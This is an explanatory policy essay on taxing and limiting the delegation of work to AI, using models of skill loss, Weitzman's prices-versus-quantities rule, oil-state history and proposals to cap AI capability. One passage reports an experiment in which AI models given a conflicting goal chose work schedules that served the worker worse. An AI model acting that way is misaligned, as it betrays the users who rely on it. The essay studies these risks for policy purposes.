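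Using a model, Szkróbka (2026) and two co-authors find that a government should instead start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones. This could happen before average wages fall, so it might give an earlier warning.

Wages are a better guide to leverage than tokens, since they partly reflect how much employers need people. But they could fall too late to serve as a warning. In one trajectory illustrated by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. A tax tied to wages would subsidise delegation while wages grew. By the time it began to discourage delegation, many offices might have let their trained staff go. Wages also don't measure whether a claimant can appeal, so a country could have both rising pay and an unaccountable benefits office.

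Even exact records of what people earn may not show whether delegation serves them. Imagine two drivers who each earn $800 a week and let an AI agent choose their shifts. One works the hours she would have chosen herself. The other would rather work ten hours less, but the agent favours the platform. Their tax returns are identical. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, prove that a government can have the same tax data in two such cases even though a tax change would affect people's welfare differently.

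Zhang and colleagues also had five AI models choose between work schedules in 4,500 runs, with each schedule scored for how well it suited the worker. Models instructed to serve the worker faithfully chose the best-scoring schedule in essentially every run. When the researchers added a conflicting goal, one model still mostly chose the best schedule, while another mostly chose schedules with lower earnings and a third mostly chose schedules with higher earnings. A tax authority would therefore need to know what the agents are trying to do as well as what their users earn.

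### Taxing decisions about other people

A government could come closer to taxing lost control by taxing decisions that an AI system makes about someone other than its user. The tax could take much of its definition from European data protection law, which has special rules for decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The rate could be lower for organisations that pass checks on their safeguards, such as an appeal panel that sometimes overturns decisions or a fallback plan that has worked in a test.

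| Tax base | Student's tutoring session | Bank's loan decision | What it tracks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold to final users | Taxed | Exempt | Consumer use |
| Computing power or electricity | Taxed more | Taxed less | Pressure on energy and hardware |
| Automated jobs | Taxed if it replaces a paid tutor | Taxed if it replaces a loan officer | Lost wages |
| Decisions about other people | Untaxed | Taxed | Lost ability to contest decisions |

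Firms would try to avoid this tax by having someone approve each decision at a glance, so that it no longer counted as automated. The authority would have to check how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the system. It would also have to tax decisions on small loans differently from decisions on mortgages, or the tax would have the same faults as a flat tax.

Most of the loss of leverage comes from work that involves no decision about anybody, such as writing software or designing packaging, so a tax on decisions would miss it. Automated jobs are a better base for taxing that loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax may therefore fall on roughly the right thing, but at a rate that measures something other than lost leverage. An appraiser who wanted to price leverage could keep the same base but would have to replace *ℓ* with an estimate of how much influence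 people lose when employers need them less, and nobody has produced such an estimate.

### A state that lives on AI

According to Korinek and Lockwood, about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. A government that relies this heavily on labour would lose about 6% of a year's revenue in wage taxes alone during a month-long general strike. If AI taxes grew until wages supplied only a fifth of revenue, the same strike would cost it less than 2%. A tax meant to make up for people's loss of leverage could therefore reduce their leverage over the state.

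Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting a burden. When people lose wages to AI, voters may ask the government to tax AI's owners and share out the proceeds. People would then rely on the government for support just as it came to rely on them less, which would shift economic influence from citizens to the state.

The tax would also give the treasury a financial stake in delegation. A private lender might have the same figures as the benefits office in the earlier tax example. If each decision it delegates does $18 of harm to others, an $18 tax would lead it to delegate 60,000 decisions and would raise $1.08 million. If new research then showed that the harm was really $36, the tax should double, but the lender would delegate only 20,000 decisions and revenue would fall to $720,000. A treasury that had already spent the $1.08 million would have a reason to doubt the research.

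Most of this dependence would come from automation itself, however, and not from the tax. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of output:

maximum share = (1 − *a*)/(1 + *ε*(1 − *a*))

Here *a* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5, labour taxes can raise at most 49% of output when capital receives 35% of income, but less than 10% when capital receives 90%. A government that refused to tax AI would still lose most of its wage tax revenue, and the owners of AI would keep the money and the political influence it can buy.

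Korinek and Lockwood also model a more distant economy in which AI systems own all the capital and people live entirely on the tax that the government collects from those systems. The best rate depends on how patient people are. If they value next year's consumption at 96% of this year's, the government should take 4% of the capital left each year after the systems spend on their own goals, and let the rest grow. The model assumes that the government wants to do its best for people, but Kulveit and colleagues ask whether it still would if it needed nothing from them.

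### What oil states suggest

Rentier states live on income from oil or other resources rather than taxes from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax take less interest in politics, and that a rentier government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. The political scientist Michael Ross found statistical support for this in 2001. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences between them.

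But dictatorships may depend on oil because they have failed to develop other industries. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases starting before they found oil, and did not find that oil made them less democratic. Norway's example suggests that what a country does before the money arrives matters a great deal. Norway was a democracy with an established tax system when it struck oil in 1969, and it is still a democracy. It puts its oil revenue into a fund, spends only about what it expects the fund to earn, and still taxes its citizens heavily.

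Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where the state pays for citizens' schooling and health care. The Gulf states are better evidence for a different worry, that people can live comfortably under a government they cannot remove.

AI differs from oil in ways that could make the problem better or worse. An oil state can sell its oil abroad, but a tax on consumer AI services raises money only if people can afford the services. The government and the AI companies may therefore have a reason to keep people solvent, but it is a weak one if they have to provide the money themselves. In the earlier example, people spend 60% of their income on the firms' product, so firms that paid a dollar in tax to support their customers would get back only 60 cents in sales.

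Oil states still need people to staff their offices, police forces and armies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian governments have depended on people who could refuse an order. A state that relied on AI for both this work and its revenue would depend on its citizens less than any oil state has, so the danger may be greater than the history of oil states suggests.

### Dividends that a government cannot easily withdraw

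Several proposals would give the public a share in AI companies, either instead of annual taxes or alongside them. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed an American Equity Fund to distribute gains from AI. Korinek and Lockwood discuss universal basic capital, in which individuals hold the shares themselves.

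Control depends partly on who holds the shares. If a fund run by ministers owns a fifth of an AI company, the ministers receive the dividends and cast the votes. If citizens own that fifth directly, they receive the dividends and can vote on how the company behaves, and a government that wants some of the money has to pass a tax. The law would probably have to stop people from selling their shares. Otherwise, those who needed cash would sell to those who didn't, and ownership would become concentrated again.

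Alaska shows how much the legal details matter. The state has invested part of its oil revenue in a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend gives Alaskans a strong reason to watch what their government does with the money, but they have no enforceable right to it. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee the dividend. In 2016, with oil revenue down, the governor cut the payment to about half what the usual formula would have given. Three current and former legislators sued, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend was subject to the ordinary budget process. The cut angered many voters, and the next governor won office promising full dividends, but legislators still set the amount each year.

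A constitutional right to the dividend would be harder to take away, particularly if independent courts could order payment and separate institutions kept the records of who owned what. It would still not replace the power to strike, because shareholders would depend on the government to obey the courts.

Governments could also use AI revenue to preserve control directly. Faivre and Cen argue that the tax could pay for oversight, which many AI regulations need but few fund adequately. It could also pay for appeal panels, legal aid and trained officials in reserve. But an audit office funded only by this tax would lose income whenever organisations delegated less, so it would have the same interest in delegation as the treasury. A legislature could avoid this by giving the office a fixed budget from general revenue. Using the money to cut taxes on wages would be more popular and would make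 people cheaper to employ, but it would also make the government depend even less on what they earn.

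## Setting a limit on delegation

A corrective tax lets the ministry delegate as many claims as it is willing to pay for. If the treasury sets the rate too low, it may find out only after the trained officials have gone. A legislature that wants more certainty can limit delegation directly, as governments have agreed on a limit for global warming. The cost depends on whether the limit applies to the share of work delegated, the loss of people's ability to do it, particular decisions, or the AI systems themselves.

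### How a temperature goal becomes a carbon budget

The Earth warms roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, put the warming at about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. This turns a temperature goal into a carbon budget, the total that people can still emit:

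carbon budget = warming still available to carbon dioxide ÷ warming per tonne

At the start of 2020, past warming and the warming that other gases would probably add left roughly 0.6°C of a 2°C limit for future carbon dioxide emissions. Dividing that by the warming each tonne of carbon dioxide causes gives about 1,300 billion tonnes. The panel's estimate, for an even chance of staying below 2°C, was 1,350 billion tonnes, or a little over 30 years of emissions at the current rate.

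The budget limits carbon, not energy, so a country that has to cut its emissions by 5% a year can still use about 2% more energy each year if it cuts the carbon per unit of energy by 7% a year.

A cap on delegation, by contrast, also limits the savings. If the benefits office may delegate only 60,000 of its 100,000 claims, it can save at most $2.7 million of the possible $4.5 million, however well it designs the delegation. To imitate a carbon budget, the legislature would have to limit the total loss of control and let the office delegate more claims as it learned to lose less control on each one. But control has no unit of measurement like the tonne, and its loss does not build up steadily as carbon dioxide does. For example, the retirement of the last person who knew how to correct wrong refusals may do more lasting damage than a thousand wrong refusals that officials later correct.

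### When a limit works better than a tax

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a regulator should prefer a limit to a tax in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator who knew every cost and benefit could get the same result with either. One who is unsure has to choose what to leave uncertain. A tax fixes what the last unit costs and lets the quantity vary, while a limit does the reverse. Weitzman's rule, applied to delegation, is to choose a limit if the harm from one more unit rises more steeply than the saving from one more unit falls. As a formula:

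advantage of a tax over a limit = *σ*² × (*c* − *h*) ÷ (2*c*²)

Here *c* is how steeply the saving falls, *h* is how steeply the harm rises, and *σ* is the typical size of the regulator's error about the saving. If the result is negative, the limit is better.

In the earlier tax example, the saving from one more claim falls by 45 cents with every thousand claims delegated, and reaches $18 at 60,000. The treasury can aim for 60,000 claims with either a tax of $18 per claim or a limit. Suppose the AI system saves $9 more on every claim than the treasury expected. The office would then delegate 80,000 claims under the tax, but still 60,000 under the limit. The table compares a case in which every claim does $18 of harm with one in which the harm rises by $1.35 with each thousand claims after the first 60,000.

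| | Constant harm | Steeply rising harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of claims to delegate | 80,000 | 65,000 |
| Loss from using the limit | $90,000 | $22,500 |
| Loss from using the tax | $0 | $202,500 |

Uncertainty about the harm is no reason to prefer either the limit or the tax unless the harm tends to rise and fall with the saving. With AI it may well, because a better system saves more money and also makes officials easier to do without. If the saving and the harm both turn out $9 higher than expected, the best number of claims is still 60,000, which the limit achieves and the tax doesn't.

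The harm from delegation probably rises fastest as an office approaches the point where it can no longer take the work back. A government could therefore tax delegation and also set a limit short of that point.

### Capping the share of work delegated

A cap on the share of work people delegate is the simplest limit to write down. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces a stream of similar tasks and hands some of them to an AI system. The person's skill *s* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. The AI's skill on the same scale is *a*, and *p* is the share of tasks delegated. Two equations describe how skill and delegation change over time:

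change in skill = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − *d* × *p* × *s*]

change in delegation = *k* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they keep and forget through the tasks they delegate. The decay parameter *d* sets how strongly they forget. In the second equation, (1 − *s*)² measures how far people's work falls short of perfect, and (1 − *a*)² does the same for the AI. People delegate more when the AI's work is better than theirs and less when it is worse, and *k* sets how quickly they adjust.

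Because skill and delegation affect each other, the model has two stable outcomes. The person either is fully skilled and delegates nothing, or has no skill left and delegates everything. Someone who loses a little skill finds the AI more useful, so they delegate more, practise less and lose more skill.

The outcome depends on where the person starts. On a graph with skill along the bottom and delegation up the side, a rising curve separates the two groups of starting points. People who start below it become fully skilled, and people who start above it lose their skill. The curve passes through a saddle point, where the person is exactly as good as the AI and practice just offsets forgetting, but almost any small change leads away towards one of the two outcomes. Delegation at the saddle point is

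*p* = (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* + *d* × *a*)

With a decay parameter of 2, the limit is 33% if the AI's skill is 0.5 and 11% if it is 0.8. Suppose someone with a skill of 0.5 delegates 20% of her work to an AI that is equally good. She is below the limit and will become fully skilled. If her employer replaces the AI with one whose skill is 0.8, she will be above the limit and will eventually lose her skill, even though she still delegates 20% of her work.

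A legal cap changes this, because delegation cannot rise past it. The equations imply that people under a cap just below the saddle-point share always overtake the AI eventually, and then choose to stop delegating. The table applies these caps to the benefits office, where each delegated claim saves $45.

| AI skill | Cap below which people overtake the AI | Most the office can save in a year |
|---|---|---|
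| 0.5 | 33% | $1,500,000 |
| 0.8 | 11% | $500,000 |
| 0.9 | 5% | $240,000 |

A fixed cap goes out of date as AI improves. If the legislature kept the cap at 33% while the AI's skill rose to 0.8, people would go on delegating a third of their work and their skill would settle at 0.5. The cap would fail if the legislature wanted people to outperform the AI, but not if it only wanted them to keep half their skill.

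Huang and Vishnoi also consider attaching a cost to each delegated task, which affects people's habits in the same way as making the AI less skilled. In the model's units, a cost of 0.21 makes an AI with a skill of 0.8 no more tempting than one with a skill of 0.5. A cost of 0.25 does the same for a perfect AI, whereas the cap in the table would have to fall to zero. In this model, then, a cost works better than a cap as AI improves.

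No legislature should copy these percentages into a law. Huang and Vishnoi chose the decay parameter for illustration, and they demonstrate how to estimate it using only invented data. They also assume that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect and so overtakes any imperfect AI, but in chess no amount of practice would let a person overtake the best programs. An office can protect skills in a way that one person cannot. If ten officials work full time deciding 10% of the claims and the AI system decides the rest, those ten stay in practice every day.

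A cap on the share is also easy to evade. In an office where half the claims are changes of address and half are disputes over income, officials could meet a 50% cap by handling all the address changes themselves and leaving every dispute to the AI system. They could also copy the system's recommendations and report the decisions as their own.

### Whether skills collapse at a critical level of AI

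*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses similar equations but adds social pressure, so that people delegate more when others do. The simulations used groups of 100 people and varied the AI's capability relative to human experts. The simulated people kept more than 80% of full skill when capability was below 0.80, 59% at 0.85, 16% at 0.90 and less than 5% at 0.95. The estimated critical capability level is about 0.85, but it ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the assumptions.

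They then estimated the capability of real systems from their scores on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the critical level is real and these tests measure capability fairly, AI passed it more than three years ago.

Huang and Vishnoi's model has no single critical level of AI capability. The boundary moves gradually as AI improves, and people who have little skill or delegate a lot cross it first. But if most people started out much alike, many of them could cross it at about the same time, which would look like a sudden collapse. In Park and colleagues' equations, the fully skilled outcome stays stable until the AI's capability reaches 1. The collapse near 0.85 appears only in the simulations, where chance events push people over the boundary earlier.

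Park and colleagues used real data, but the data could not reveal a critical level. They fitted the rate of forgetting to one finding each about school students, endoscopists, GPS users and airline pilots. They acknowledge that the model was bound to fit, because it had one adjustable number for each finding. The experiment on students showed that they learned less of a new topic, not that they forgot anything, and later studies have not confirmed the endoscopists' loss of skill.

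In their larger test, Park and colleagues fitted the model to 102 average maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The model accounted for about 95% of the variation with only three parameters. But many other things affected schools in those years, including the pandemic, and hardly any pupils were using capable AI. Park and colleagues call the critical level a hypothesis derived from the model.

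### Requiring people to be able to take the work back

A legislature could let the office decide what share of its work to delegate to AI, but require it to keep a minimum ability to do the work without AI. US aviation has a milder version of this. Since 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration has advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand when their workload is low, so that they can still do it when the autopilot fails.

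A rule might require the benefits office to show every year that people could decide all its claims for a week with the AI system switched off. The fallback plan described earlier would meet this requirement for $2.52 per claim, leaving the office $42.48 of its $45 saving. A 33% cap would leave only $15, averaged over all claims.

The floor sacrifices less than a cap on delegation because it limits the loss of capacity instead of the delegation that may cause it. The office can keep delegating more as long as it passes the test, just as a country can use more energy while emitting less carbon. The office also benefits from finding cheaper ways to pass, such as realistic simulations, a reserve of trained staff shared with other offices, or simpler rules that people can relearn quickly. A floor therefore restores some of the separability that a cap removes.

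A floor works only for tasks that people could do themselves. At $5 a decision, the legislature might have every claim reassessed monthly, which would mean 1.2 million decisions a year. A hundred officials could not take that over. The floor would have to require only that they could return to yearly decisions, and claimants would have to accept slower service in an emergency. A floor also would not preserve the officials' leverage, or their discretion in the claims that the system decides.

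How much practice people need is unclear. In Park and colleagues' simulations with an AI capability of 0.9, people without mandatory practice kept 16% of full skill. Those who did 20% of tasks without AI kept 31%, and people passed the 50% that the researchers treat as resilient only when they did 40%. Huang and Vishnoi's formula, with a decay parameter of 2, would give 11% and 25% if people did those shares of tasks themselves. Because these estimates differ so much, testing what people can do makes more sense than prescribing hours of practice.

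People can also spend practice hours on the wrong skill. According to research cited by Park and colleagues, pilots largely kept their manual flying skills but became worse at the thinking that flight computers did for them. An airline could follow the advice on manual flying and still have crews who lose track of where the aircraft is.

Advice is easy to ignore if nobody checks. In 2016, the US transport department's inspector general found that the aviation agency was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. A benefits office could also make its test too easy by holding it in a quiet week, calling in only its best people, or letting them consult the AI system. Inspectors could prevent most of this by choosing the week and the staff themselves and checking a sample of the decisions.

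### Reserving decisions for people

Some decisions might stay with people no matter how much money delegating them would save. The European Union's AI Act takes a step in this direction by classifying systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. An office that uses such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

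However, the Act does not require a person to decide each claim. It comes closest to such a rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Public authorities already using a system by then have until August 2030, unless its design changes significantly. The Act also exempts systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, provided they do not profile people. A vendor therefore has a reason to describe its product as sorting files, even if officials nearly always follow its recommendations.

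A stricter law could let the AI system approve claims but never refuse them. If the system would otherwise refuse 20% of claims, officials would decide those 20,000 at $50 each, and the office would still save $35 per claim on average. Twenty officials would keep in practice by deciding these claims, and a person would consider every claim before it was refused. The office could evade the rule by having the system approve smaller payments or return difficult claims as incomplete. The rule would also not address overpayments by the system.

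In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Reserving this decision for humans costs almost nothing in wages, but their countries give up speed when a leader may have only minutes to respond to a warning.

A government could keep a promise to reserve the nuclear launch decision for humans while letting an AI system decide which warnings its leader saw. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, rightly judged it a false alarm. He had no power to launch missiles, so a rule that reserved only the launch decision for humans would have allowed an AI system to replace him.

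Armed forces would give up more by keeping people in control of other weapons. A drone that needs permission to fire is of little use once the enemy has jammed its radio. US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 but have not agreed on a binding treaty.

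### Limiting the capability of AI

Another approach is to limit AI systems' capabilities rather than their uses. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI companies would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limit would therefore rise as people became better at overseeing AI.

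OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Companies keep finding ways to build better models with the same amount of computing power, which is one advantage of limiting perplexity instead.

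Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls the measure an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to do things like write code and solve scientific problems. According to a Japanese summary of the reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he adds that companies could shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

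The figures in oaoage's summary support the first objection. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text about equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 compared with 149.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52% of the pace of the best downloadable models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, particularly once companies had to put all their effort into the methods that the cap still allowed.

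A limit on capability is also an imprecise way to protect control. It would hold back a system that searches for new medicines as much as one that replaces officials. If existing models can decide benefit claims, the limit would not stop a benefits office from using them. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, it would stop the boundary from moving further but would not move it back.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their computing power. The first measures delegation and the second measures control, so both are closer to the problem than perplexity is. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor its figures, since a company reporting its own figures could choose flattering definitions.

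### Pressure to get round a limit

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value is lost to a limit, the more people gain by evading it. The table compares what the benefits office would gain by evading each kind of limit, averaged over all its claims.

| Limit | Saving left per claim | Gain from evading it | Likely way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 33% of claims delegated | $15.00 | $30.00 | Officials copy the system's recommendations |
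| Tested ability to take the work back | $42.48 | $2.52 | Easy tests |
| Officials decide all refusals | $35.00 | $10.00 | The system approves smaller payments |
| Cap on AI capability | $45.00, if existing systems are good enough | Nothing for the office, but potentially a lot for AI companies | Progress that the measure misses |

The office has no competitors, but a private lender that obeyed an expensive limit could lose customers to one that evaded it. Countries face similar pressure, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries restrict AI, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. They therefore expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, though perhaps important ones while people work on better solutions.

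A country can reduce this pressure by applying its limits to every organisation that makes decisions about its residents, wherever the computers are. A foreign lender would then gain nothing in that market by delegating more. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign systems if their output is used in the EU. Such rules do not help the country's own firms when they compete abroad, and they are no use in a war.

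Cheaper limits are therefore likely to last longer, even if they protect less in theory. A ministry might accept a yearly test for decades, while a cap that cost it $3 million a year would be challenged in every budget.

### Acting before the loss becomes permanent

The case for a firm limit rests largely on losses that people cannot undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Neither heavy dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control is enough by itself.

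A legislature can decide where to limit delegation by asking, for each function, who would take the work back if something went wrong, what they would need, and how long it would take. Processing changes of address needs no limit, because any competent clerk could take it over by the following week. Limits are needed for audits, courts and running elections, because people use them to reverse other mistakes.

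A permanent loss of control is hard to see coming. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failing to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Proving that would require explaining why no realistic way to recover remained, and a legislature that waited for such proof would be too late to act.

Ordinary performance figures can be misleading. In Huang and Vishnoi's invented data, a worker with a skill of 0.70 starts by delegating 20% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.8. Over four periods, her skill falls to 0.60 and her delegation rises to 38%. The error in her finished work, including the AI's part, rises from 0.080 to 0.114 on the model's measure. But if she ends up delegating everything, error falls to 0.040, half its starting level. A manager who looked only at the finished work would think the problem was gone, although the worker could no longer do the job herself.

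The office therefore has to measure what people can do without AI. Huang and Vishnoi recommend giving people randomly chosen tasks to do without it, since those who pick their own may keep the easy ones. Park and colleagues suggest also watching for signs that often precede collapse in other complex systems, such as slower recovery from small setbacks and wider swings in performance. Nobody has yet shown that these signs appear before people lose skills by relying on AI.

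The office also needs time to respond once it sees a decline. If the decline is steady, it should act when the test score falls to

minimum score + yearly decline × (years between tests + years needed to respond)

Suppose at least 50% of the former officials must pass for the fallback plan to work, and the pass rate is falling by 15 percentage points a year. With yearly tests and nine months needed to train replacements, the office should start training when the rate falls to about 76%. If it waited until 55%, the rate would drop below 50% before the replacements were ready. The office should also check the former officials' ages, because a third of them could be planning to retire next spring and the test would not show it.
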